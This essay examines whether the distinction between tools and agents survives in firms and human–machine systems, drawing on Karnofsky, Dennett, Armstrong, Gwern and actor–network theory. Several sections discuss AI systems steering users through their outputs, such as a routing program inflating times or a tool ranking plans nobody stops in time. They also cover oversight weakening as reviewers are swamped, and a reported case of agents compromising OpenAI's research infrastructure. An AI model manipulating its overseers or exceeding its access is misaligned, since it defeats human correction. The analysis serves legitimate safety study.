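# Does the difference between tools and agents hold for systems made of many people and machines?

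## Tools, agents and systems made of both

A tool serves a user's purpose and does not change how it works to pursue an aim of its own. An agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected results, and would act differently if it learned that those results had changed. A hammer is a tool and a carpenter is an agent, and most everyday cases are just as clear. The distinction matters to philosophers who study what it takes to have a purpose, and to people debating which artificial intelligence systems might work against those who run them. It is harder to apply to firms, markets and networks of computer programs, where many people and machines act together. Some argue that in these cases it is meaningless to ask whether the whole system, or any one part, is a tool or an agent.

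Suppose a delivery firm runs forty vans. Every morning a routing program takes in the day's addresses, the traffic and each van's capacity, and displays a list of stops for a dispatcher. She usually accepts the list, but sometimes changes it, for example because she knows that a loading bay floods. She then sends it to the drivers, who more or less follow it. Managers watch the cost per parcel and decide what the program should count as a good route and whether to keep using it. The program looks like a tool, since all it does is display a list. But the firm as a whole looks like an agent. If the price of diesel doubles, it will probably shorten its routes or buy electric vans, and an outsider can foresee this without knowing which manager will sign the order.

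The answers affect what to do when something goes wrong. Suppose the vans have started speeding down a street with a school on it. If the program is a tool that ranks routes by travel time, a programmer can add a penalty for that street, and the program will apply it like any other number. If the program is an agent that aims for short delivery times, it might work around the correction, for instance by showing dispatchers inflated times for the slower streets. And if the firm is an agent, fixing the program may achieve little, because managers who still want to lower the cost per parcel can press the drivers in some other way.

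### Karnofsky's two sets of instructions

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the contrast precisely enough to apply to such a program. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why he would not recommend donations to that institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He objected, among other things, that its staff took for granted that such a machine would be an agent. LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, credits him with coining the term "tool AI" in it.

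On his account, a tool and an agent both start with the instruction to calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool's next instruction is to summarise the calculation for a user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P, while the agent's is to execute A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. The program scores several possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings, ask again or ignore the screen. Karnofsky concedes that one could fit a utility function (a numerical measure of how much a system prefers each outcome) to what Google Maps does, but says that one could do so for any set of actions. No such function drives the program, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody.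 He adds that the same software can often run as either a tool or an agent. Watson, the quiz program, was in "agent mode" when it answered aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

The delivery firm's program compares routes by their expected results, and it will list different stops if the traffic data change, but it does not choose what to display by the effect the display will have on the dispatcher. If a dispatcher distrusts the tunnel and strikes it out every day, adding ten minutes to the deliveries, a program that chose its outputs to shorten deliveries might overstate the time by the bridge so that the dispatcher would accept the tunnel. Karnofsky's tool will list the tunnel first again the next day, with accurate times, because its instructions don't include getting the dispatcher to comply.

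One objection he addressed was that good scores need good data, and collecting data is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool treats the data set D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports that too, and a person decides whether to collect it.

As Karnofsky states, the definition requires that programmers be able to separate the calculation from whatever comes after it. In 2012 he thought they could do this in most or all modern software. The definition also applies to only one program at a time. In the delivery firm, the program calculates and the drivers execute, so the firm as a whole does both. Whether a person who follows a tool's advice forms an agent together with the tool is a separate question.

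### Coal mines and the word "sociotechnical"

A sociotechnical system consists of people, machines and rules of work that produce results together. The firm as a whole is one, as are hospitals and stock exchanges. The term grew out of English coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, encouraged the fellows it was training for industrial field work to revisit their old industries. One of them, a former miner named Ken Bamforth, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that the men on one seam had organised the work in a way the institute had not seen before.

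Eric Trist, the colleague who visited, described the case three decades later in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). By his account, mechanised "longwall" mining had brought large numbers of men together on one face, given each man a single task, and left supervisors to coordinate them from outside, often by coercion. Some men had left the industry for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. In the new seam, small groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. They were reviving a practice from before the machines, but at a higher level of mechanisation. Trist found low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there, while conventional faces in the same pit had all the industry's usual problems.

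He concluded that the machinery did not dictate the organisation, and that results depended on how well the two fitted each other. Trist and Bamforth (1951) paired the "social structure" of the work system with its "technological content" in the subtitle of *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*. In *Socio-Technical Approach*, which reports on later studies in the Durham pits, Trist, Higgin and colleagues traced the practice of treating a production unit as a sociotechnical system to the 1951 paper.

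The story is weak evidence that self-governing groups raise output. Trist's retelling gives no figures for the new seam, and organisation was not the only difference there, since better roof control had made it possible to work shorter faces. The story better supports studying people and equipment together, which requires much less evidence, because it shows that two faces in one pit could run very differently.

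Trist wanted the concept to work at several scales, from a single department through a whole organisation to an industry or a society. For the delivery firm, these would be the dispatch room, the company and the city's freight trade. He still treated people and equipment as distinct, as the two "substantive factors" in his scheme. The goal of the research programme was to improve the match between them, with the worker as a complement to the machine and not an extension of it. So one can hold that results come from the whole arrangement and still distinguish sharply between the people and the equipment in it.

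### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agents from the viewpoint of someone who has to predict them. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer and wanting to know its next move. He describes three ways to predict it, which he calls stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do by applying the laws of nature to its actual state, following the energy through the circuits until type strikes paper. This would work in principle, but in practice it is hopeless except for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged chess computer will not reply. Someone taking the design stance instead reads the program to work out what the machine is programmed to do. This assumes that every part functions as it should, so it fails when one malfunctions. People take the design stance towards a typewriter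 when they expect the bell to ring near the margin.

Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the program. They ascribe goals to the computer (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules of chess) and information (where the pieces stand), and ask what the most rational move would be. This is riskier than predicting from the design stance, because it assumes that the design is good as well as that the machine works as designed. A program that handles knights badly will make moves that no rational player would. Yet Dennett observed in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player.

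Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can, without contradiction, adopt the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He also thinks the prediction doesn't depend on whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. Someone who prefers to speak of an information store and goal specifications will do the same calculation and expect the same move.

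Karnofsky lists the chess program Rybka as a tool, while Dennett's player treats chess programs as rational opponents. Karnofsky and Dennett do not disagree about any fact, but Karnofsky looks at what the program does with its calculation, and Dennett at what an outsider has to assume to predict the result. So being predictable from the intentional stance is not enough to make something an agent in the sense given at the start. A program that looked up good moves in an enormous stored table would seem rational to its opponent without selecting any move for its expected results. Formal researchers have therefore looked for tests that can distinguish such a program from one that does select moves that way.

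The stances also apply to the delivery firm. The outsider who expects the firm to switch to electric vans when the price of diesel doubles is taking the intentional stance towards it, and a consultant who traces how an order passes from screen to van is taking the design stance. How good the outsider's prediction is depends on how coherently the firm acts.

### Three claims that people run together

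People who doubt the distinction between tools and agents may mean that it has no sharp boundary, that it depends on the observer, or that it is useless. An argument can easily shift from one of these claims to another, but they need different evidence, and only the last would be a reason to drop the distinction.

It is fairly clear that the difference between tools and agents has no sharp boundary. The delivery firm could change its program a little at a time. At first the program displays a list and waits. Then it sends the list to the vans unless the dispatcher objects within ten minutes. After a year the dispatchers have stopped looking, and eventually someone removes the button. The program now acts on its own calculation, which it didn't do at the beginning, but any choice of a day when it became an agent would be arbitrary. Karnofsky describes a similar gradual change. He would give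 a tool more autonomy in collecting data over time, by skipping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable.

The lack of a sharp boundary does not make the distinction between tools and agents useless. The firm charges extra for parcels over 20 kilograms. That threshold is arbitrary, since there is no exact weight at which a parcel becomes heavy, but a driver can still tell a parcel of two kilograms from one of forty. Showing that the distinction is useless would take a further premise, for example that nearly all the cases anyone cares about are borderline, or that nothing else of interest changes along the scale. Perhaps that is true of firms and markets, but the blurred boundary alone does not show it.

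Dennett's version of the distinction depends on the observer. He says explicitly that something is an intentional system only relative to a predictor and the strategy that predictor has adopted. Other choices may matter too, such as where the observer draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings. The general claim that a system counts as an agent only relative to such choices is called frame-dependence.

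Dennett did not think this makes the label a matter of taste. *True Believers* considers the view that having a belief is like having style or talent, in that it depends on what the observer is interested in. Dennett refuses to choose between that view and its opposite, and calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". Observers can choose the stance but not whether its predictions come true. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he contrasts an Earthling who predicts people from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who charts their physical paths. The Earthling's success would look like a marvel to anyone without the intentional stance. Dennett says there that human affairs contain patterns that stay the same despite a great many physical disturbances, which a predictor will miss by refusing to look for them.

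Dennett's comparison of beliefs with centres of gravity makes the point more simply. In *Real Patterns*, he notes that some philosophers attacked the comparison because centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others because they are obviously real. Both groups use them, and a driver loading a tall van needs to keep its centre of gravity low whichever group is right. Observer-dependence would make a description useless only if predictions turned out equally well (or equally badly) whatever stance or boundary the observer picked, which can be tested.

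A distinction can also be sharp without being useful. The firm could sort its parcels by whether the addressee's surname has an odd or even number of letters. This distinction has no borderline cases and every observer would agree on it, but it wouldn't help the firm deliver parcels.

The claim that the distinction is useless therefore needs its own argument, and the 2012 debate contains some attempts. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, several commenters said that the distinction hardly matters to the danger from AI, because anyone who has a tool can easily turn it into an agent and will want to. One sketched a program that reports its leading action and then waits for somebody to press Enter to achieve peace on earth. Another said that a program that advised a human stock trader would lose to automated traders that act within milliseconds. These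 are serious points about incentives, but they rely on the distinction that the commenters play down. If people will convert tools into agents because agents are faster and do more, then the two must differ in a way that people value.

One commenter went further and argued that a *general-purpose* tool is an incoherent idea. On this view, a system that solves only problems of a kind specified in advance is narrow software, while one that solves problems in general must already have the goal of finding the best answer. If that is right, no very capable system is a tool. The argument doesn't change how the routing program is classified, because that program is narrow.

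Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, says he once thought the distinction was a strong candidate for explaining why experts were unconcerned about AI risk, but has since changed his view. Open Philanthropy's fuller account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives three reasons. He had not seen AI researchers use the argument, which made him doubt that the distinction was important at all. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward, seemed likely to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Newer methods also made it very hard to see how a program reached its results. He still thought the tool approach might have potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

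The last of those grounds somewhat weakens his original definition, because if nobody can find the step where a trained program scores its options, nobody can separate it from the step that follows. But even if people can't build tools, or won't bother to, it may still help to know whether one is dealing with a tool or an agent. In the case of the delivery firm, a council officer who wants the vans to slow down outside the school has to decide whether to write to the programmers or to the managers. Anyone who thinks the distinction is useless has to show that it doesn't help her decide.

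## A person using a tool compared with an agent

If the council officer complained about the speeding vans, the delivery firm might answer that a dispatcher approves every route and the program only makes suggestions. This assumes that a person using a tool is safer than a program acting alone. In the discussion that followed Karnofsky's essay, one commenter asked why anyone should assume so. The commenter imagined two systems. S1 is a person together with a tool that she uses to reach some goal G efficiently. S2 is an artificial agent that reaches G efficiently with no person involved. In steps, the argument is:

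1. S1, a person using a tool, reaches G efficiently.
2. S2, an artificial agent, reaches G equally well.
3. All that matters in choosing between two systems is whether one endorses the goal they reach.
4. So there is no reason to prefer S1 to S2.

The commenter accepted that S1 contains a tool and that S2 is an agent, but denied that this difference is a reason to choose one over the other. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who prefers S1 must reject at least one premise.

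One reply in the thread was that the person already has a moral sense from evolution, so nobody has to work out how to write one into a machine. This is a problem for the second premise. Suppose G is to deliver the day's parcels in the fewest driving hours. A program that sent its lists straight to the vans might do that as well as the dispatcher, or better. But the dispatcher also keeps vans away from the loading bay when it floods, and she would presumably refuse a list that sent a driver through a street party, although nobody told her to.

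The argument seems strong only while G is ambiguous. If G covers only what somebody wrote down, the second premise is easy to satisfy, but the third is false because the firm cares about more than driving hours. If G covers everything the firm would care about on reflection, the third premise is nearly trivial, but somebody then has to build an agent that pursues all of it, which the person was supposed to make unnecessary.

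The commenter accepted the reply but doubted that human morality was reliable enough, and thought it might be best if neither tools nor agents ever became that powerful. This doubt about human morality is a reason to worry about S1, but it isn't evidence that S2 is as good.

The other reply was that people can keep one another in check if almost everyone has the tool. This is an objection to the third premise, which compares two systems as if each were the only one in the world.

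This is the weaker reply, because it isn't specific to tools. If almost everyone had an artificial agent, the agents might also keep one another in check, so long as they had different goals. People who all use the same tool may also make the same mistakes, in which case they aren't independent checks on it. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic and can make driving in an area much worse.

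### A calculator in a box

A later commenter offered a definition that helps to classify S1: a thing is tool-like to the extent that one cannot usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world outside it. A calculator turns 2 + 2 into 4 regardless of what the answer leads to. One could say that it prefers correct answers, but that preference depends on which keys someone has pressed, and describing it this way would not help to predict anything beyond the display. An engineer can build the calculator into a larger machine that does pursue some outcome in the world, and the calculator will work as it did before. The classification therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, since the calculator is still a tool but the whole machine is not.

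These two descriptions are compatible because they describe different things. (Whether agency always depends on where someone draws such a line is a larger question.) By the same reasoning, S1 as a whole is an agent, not a tool, because the dispatcher and her program together select routes for their expected results and would select others if those results changed. The comparison in the original argument is therefore between two agents, one of which includes a person. Her value must lie in what she can do from her position, such as noticing a bad plan and refusing it, since her presence doesn't keep S1 from having goals.

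### Plans that steer their reader

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a very capable tool could undermine this ability merely by listing plans. He imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. He expects it to list endless variations on killing and lobotomising people, and the plans people would want to choose, such as curing all diseases, might not appear. He grants that the list would still be useful, because people could see that the tool was not doing what they meant and revise it.

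Armstrong's more serious worry is that the plans would not have such plain names. An efficient plan might consist of funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long sequence of commands, and readers would have to judge it by the tool's summary. Someone has to specify what makes a summary good, which Armstrong thinks is nearly the whole problem. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, "cure all humans" could count as a good summary of a plan to lobotomise everyone. People can't set the standard by comparing sample summaries either, because they don't know what plans the samples describe.

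Armstrong finds one advantage in the tool. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one at a time. A tool would not propose that plan, because it would fail when the users became suspicious after the first few deaths and stopped. But by the same logic, the highest-ranked plans will be those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Plans also tend to go better with a superintelligent adviser, so the ranking will favour plans in which people keep consulting the tool.

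Some commenters objected that a tool reports which plans would score best if people carried them out, and does not choose what to report in order to bring about a high score. Another commenter replied that this depends on whether the score accounts for how people react to seeing the plan.

The delivery firm's program could score each list either as written or by how long the vans actually take. Suppose the route through the tunnel takes 360 minutes and the route over the bridge takes 365, but the dispatcher always strikes out the tunnel route, and her altered route takes 370. Scoring the lists as written would put the tunnel first, while scoring them by actual time would put the bridge first, because the tunnel list leads to 370 minutes once she has changed it. Scoring by actual time is harmless here, and even helpful, but it would also favour a misleading display if that made her less likely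 to alter a fast list.

The program that scores by actual times is an agent, even though it only displays lists, because it chooses them partly for their effect on the dispatcher. Armstrong's point about steering applies to it, but not to the program that scores lists as written, which is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

The problem of the summary affects both a person using a tool and an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, gives two examples in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

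Yudkowsky argues that the obvious remedy, requiring plans that the user can understand, means the program must model the user and choose explanations by their effect on what the user believes. In the delivery firm, the program that scores lists as written would become one that selects its output for its effect on the dispatcher. Yudkowsky adds that he had tried, without much progress, to say precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion.

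### Why competition removes the person

Gwern's main argument is that even if a person with a tool is safer, people will keep replacing the pair with an agent, partly because the agent is faster. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can multiply the number of decisions by at most 1/*h*, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. A trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay can run at most twice as fast as it does now, so a rival without an overseer will beat it.

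The person may also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's remaining role was mainly to prepare openings.

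Chess is unusually favourable to this argument, however, because the rules state the whole goal. A player who wants to win has no further wishes that the program might overlook, so S2 can reach everything in G. A dispatcher who makes as many mistakes as the chess players may still be worth keeping to handle cases like the flooded loading bay.

In the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky had considered a version of the argument from competition, in which programmers build agents in a race for power. He thought that such a programmer would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of greed, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe agents. The right response, in his view, would be security measures to stop the launch. But the pressure that Gwern describes doesn't require anyone to be so reckless. Drivers want to reach their destination,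 and would gladly skip the directions and the driving. Yudkowsky also observes that most software already acts without a user's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car changes its fuel mix.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to try. The Go program AlphaGo first reached a professional standard by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games did not contain. More generally, an agent can always do what a tool does by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The comparison is also based on performance at a given task, so it ignores anything the task leaves out.

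Gwern acknowledges that Drexler (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues that tools for narrow domains will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern also concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### How much one reviewer can stop

The numbers in this example are invented. A program produces N plans a day, of which 1% are harmful. A reviewer can read 100 plans a day and stops 90% of the harmful ones she reads. Plans she doesn't read go ahead.

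On an average day there are 0.01 × N harmful plans. If N is at least 100, the reviewer reads one of them on average and stops it nine times out of ten. The average number carried out is therefore 0.01 × N − 0.9, or 0.01 × (N − 90).

| Plans a day | Harmful plans carried out without review | Harmful plans carried out with review | Share of harmful plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
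| 1,000 | 10 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.1 | 0.9% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. At 100 plans a day she makes S1 ten times safer than the program alone, but at 10,000 she makes almost no difference, although the firm could still truthfully say it employs a human reviewer.

The firm could instead hold back every plan the reviewer hasn't read. Only 0.1 harmful plans a day would then go ahead, however large N became, but at 10,000 plans a day, 9,900 would be left waiting, and Gwern expects competitors to exploit that delay. The firm could also hire a hundred reviewers, who would together let through 10 harmful plans a day. Or it could have a second program choose which 100 plans a single reviewer reads. If that program found all the harmful plans, she would also let through 10 a day, but her usefulness would depend on a program she can't check.

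Something similar has happened in software companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a firm whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests, which are code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are accepted. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The firm reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI and the load on each reviewer had doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

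But the rate at which engineers reversed changes and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. An automated reviewer often checked the changes that no person read, unlike the unread plans in the illustration, and it may have caught much of what a person would have. These results are good evidence about faults that engineers notice and undo, but weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear.

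Other evidence on code review is mixed. Developers quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the extra volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review, and one company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) surveyed earlier research and found that reviewers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in some studies and more often in others.

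A person can also read a plan without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't, development of that piece would stop until they can. Such an audit would directly test whether the person in S1 can exercise the judgement attributed to her in the first reply.

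### Karnofsky's forecast in 2026

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work. He argued this partly because software that could run as a tool kept becoming intelligent in new domains. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring actions before executing any of them, in which case programmers could always leave out the execution.

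In 2023, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Holden Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, programs that produce text or images on request. But the contributor thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning these programs into agents as fast as they could.

By 2026 this was true inside the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. The agents write code, monitor experiments and troubleshoot equipment. Much of this work does not fit Karnofsky's separation of steps, because an agent fixing a broken experiment often has to run it to find out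 what to try next.

Karnofsky was wrong about the default, then, but people still take part in the work. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure leaves out tasks that failed or had an unclear outcome, and it relies on OpenAI's own automated classification. It also doesn't show why people intervened. A researcher who reminds an agent which data set to use is helping it reach G, whereas the reply about moral judgement concerned a person who might reject the plan altogether.

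Anthropic's category "leads" describes this arrangement. Bodkin and colleagues report that the company said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. The person is working with an agent, so the arrangement is neither S1 nor S2 of the original argument. The case for preferring it to an agent alone still depends on whether the person understands what she approves and has time to look at it.

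OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. People could still stop the system, but in this case only after the agents had acted.

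## Social theories that spread action over people and things

A dispatcher and her routing program together form an agent, even when the program alone is a tool. Some sociologists think that people share nearly all their actions with things in this way. The best-known version is actor–network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and others developed in Paris in the early 1980s while studying how scientists and engineers work. They use the same terms for people and things, so the delivery firm's vans, screens and maps count as actors, just as its drivers do. If this is the right way to describe the firm, there may be no point in sorting its parts into tools and agents.

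### A person with a gun

In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) wants to escape the "dualist paradigm" that separates people from things. Using the American argument about guns as one of his cases, he argues that a person and a gun together are a new actor. Campaigners against guns say that guns kill people, as if the weapon turned a good citizen into a murderer. The National Rifle Association answers that people kill people, and that a gun only makes its owner more efficient at what he would have done anyway. Latour thinks both sides wrongly assume that the person and the gun stay the same when they come together. Someone who meant only to hurt his enemy may want to kill him once he is holding a gun, and a gun in a raised hand is no longer the harmless object it was in the drawer.

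Some of this is a matter of fact. Hardly anyone denies that a person is more dangerous with a gun than without one. Whether holding a gun also changes what people want is less obvious, and finding out would require comparing similar quarrels with and without guns. But even if it does, one could say that the gun changed its owner's mind and still hold that only the owner has a mind. Counting the person and the gun together as the actor is a further step, and it depends on what Latour means by "actor".

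### Scallops and fishermen

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, studies a failed attempt to restock the declining scallop population of St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. Three marine biologists had seen scallop farming in Japan, where larvae attach themselves to collectors hung in the sea, and wanted to know whether the French species would do the same. Callon follows a rule he calls generalised symmetry, which requires him to explain conflicting viewpoints in the same terms. He also gives up any prior distinction between the natural and the social, so he describes the scallops in the language he uses for the fishermen.

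In his account, the biologists first made themselves indispensable by arguing that the other parties' goals all depended on whether larvae would attach to collectors. The fishermen wanted a living, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops "wanted" to survive. The biologists then tried to keep each party in its role, using the collectors to shelter the larvae from currents and predators, and meetings and charts to keep the support of the fishermen's delegates. Finally, they took the larvae on the collectors to represent all the scallops in the bay, and a handful of delegates to represent all the fishermen.

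The few larvae and delegates turned out not to represent the rest. In later trials, most larvae did not attach to the collectors, and one Christmas Eve the fishermen dredged up the scallops that their delegates had agreed to protect. Callon treats both events as betrayals.

### What the theory means by "actor"

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 paper that applies sociology and anthropology to AI, give the theory's definition: an actor is whatever makes a difference. With that definition, the argument about the gun is short:

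1. An actor is whatever makes a difference to what happens.
2. A gun makes a difference to what happens in a quarrel.
3. So the gun is an actor.

The argument is valid, but only because the definition is so broad. A tool that made no difference would be useless, so every working tool is an actor in this sense. The routing program and the gun can therefore each be both an actor and a tool, and the rain that floods the loading bay is an actor too.

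Concluding that the distinction between tools and agents is empty requires the further premise that making a difference is all that matters about actors. The examples of the gun and the scallops don't support that premise. Callon's symmetry is a rule for describing a case, and a sensible one for a sociologist who doesn't want to decide in advance which side of a scientific controversy was right. But Callon sets aside only the distinctions people make before they study a case, so he can still find one afterwards.

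The weak definition is still useful for deciding where to look. An investigator who wants to know why the vans speed past the school might look only at the drivers' attitudes. If she has to list everything that makes a difference, she will also find the countdown on the dashboard, the width of the road and the timetable at the depot. Any of these may be easier to change than the drivers' attitudes.

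### A cockpit that remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, who studied thinking as an ethnographer, describes how an airliner's crew prepares to land. As the plane slows, the pilots have to extend its wing flaps at speeds that depend on its weight. They find the card for that weight in a booklet, prop it where both can see it, and slide small markers around the rim of the airspeed dial to the speeds on the card. During the descent, the pilot flying the plane only has to see where the needle is relative to the markers, without recalling any numbers.

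Hutchins asks questions about the cockpit that psychologists usually ask about a person, such as where it stores information and how it retrieves it. He concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on a very weak definition of remembering. Without the cards and markers, the pilots would have to keep the numbers in their heads and would probably make more mistakes. Studying only the pilots' memories would not explain why the flaps come out on time.

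But a system can remember without choosing. If someone enters the wrong weight, the markers will sit at the wrong speeds until a pilot notices, and only a pilot would move them to avoid a bad landing. So one can say that the cockpit remembers and still call the markers tools.

*Where the action is* (Rammert, 2008) draws on Hutchins's earlier case of a warship whose navigation team brought it into San Diego harbour after its navigation system had failed. One sailor looked for landmarks, another measured angles and a third plotted lines, and they settled into a working arrangement that nobody had planned. Rammert then asks who flies an Airbus full of tourists to Tenerife. The captain, the obvious answer, depends on a co-pilot and on controllers on the ground. The airline chose the route and the departure time. The autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction for most of the flight,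 and the automatic landing system sometimes limits the pilot's ability to intervene.

Rammert answers that the right unit is the whole "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs. That is a good answer for someone who wants to explain how two hundred tourists got to Tenerife, but not for a passenger who falls ill and needs the plane to land in Lisbon. She has to reach someone who can change the destination. Rammert recommends his concept only where the technology is advanced and its operation closely interwoven with what people do, so he doesn't claim that it replaces the ordinary answer everywhere. (Whether agency itself depends on how much one includes in the unit is a separate argument.)

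### Rammert's levels

Rammert agrees with Latour that one shouldn't reserve all action for people, but complains that Latour's concept of agency treats everything alike. Rammert proposes a five-level scale for technical objects and applies it to a brake.

| Level | Description | The brake |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | A simple mechanical brake |
| Semi-active | Does one thing by itself | A brake that a small motor drives |
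| Re-active | Has a feedback loop | A brake connected to a measuring instrument |
| Pro-active | Starts itself by program | A high-speed train's brake that monitors conditions and decides when to act |
| Co-operative | Consists of parts that coordinate themselves | Brakes on different wheels that exchange data |

The scale is meant to replace a two-way division with degrees, but Rammert keeps a threshold for agency. He thinks the language of mechanics is enough to describe the lowest two or three levels. In his view, it makes sense to speak of agency only when parts of a system can behave in more than one way, their surroundings change what they do, and some of them look for information in order to choose.

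A second scale covers people as well as machines. At its lowest level, "causality", anything that has an effect counts, and it makes no difference whether a bank clerk or a cash machine hands over the money. The next level is "contingency", the ability to act differently and choose between options. At the highest level, "intentionality", Rammert asks whether people use the vocabulary of intentions to interpret or control a machine, much as Dennett's chess player does, rather than whether the machine really has intentions.

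These scales measure how much a thing does by itself, which is not quite what separates a tool from an agent. The train's brakes are at the top of the first scale, but they don't change how they work to pursue an aim of their own, and an engineer who wants them to grip later can reset them. The routing program that scores its lists by actual driving times only displays text, but it is an agent because it can steer the dispatcher. She has more reason to be wary of it than a passenger has of the brakes.

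The contingency level is closer to the idea of an agent, because an agent must be able to act otherwise. But a program that picked among five routes at random could also act otherwise, and its choices would not depend on their results. Rammert's degrees are useful for describing machines, but the distinction between tools and agents is still needed.

### Collins and Yearley's game of chicken

In *Epistemological chicken* (1992), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked Callon's symmetry. The title refers to a game in which players run across the road in front of cars, and the last to cross wins. They thought that sociologists of science were competing in a similar way to give up one more piece of common sense, and that Callon and Latour had gone furthest by treating scallops and automatic door-closers as capable of action.

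Their main objection is that Callon's account depends on whether the larvae attached themselves to the collectors, and a sociologist, who has no special knowledge of larvae, has to take the biologists' word for it. But sociologists of science had spent years explaining scientific claims without first assuming that they were true. If sociologists treat the scallops as actors, and only biologists can report what scallops do, the biologists regain the authority that sociologists had been trying to examine.

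In their reply, *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) treat this as an accusation of bringing back naturalism, the view that nature settles scientific disputes, and technical determinism, the view that machines shape society by themselves. They deny it, arguing that Collins and Yearley can imagine only explanations from nature or from society, and so assume that anyone who gives scallops a role must be explaining from nature. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people come to divide the world into nature and society, which they could hardly do if they took the division for granted.

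This deals with the charge of determinism, but less well with the question of evidence. Callon's single vocabulary for people and things hides the fact that he would have to check his descriptions of them in different ways. He can ask a fisherman why he went out on Christmas Eve, compare the answer with the price of scallops, and decide that the man is lying. To find out why the larvae stayed off the collectors, somebody has to vary the depth, the material or the current. Likewise, an investigator at the delivery firm can interview a dispatcher but has to run tests on the program.

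Still, relying on experts doesn't make an account worthless. A historian of the Airbus, for example, would have to trust engineers about the autopilot.

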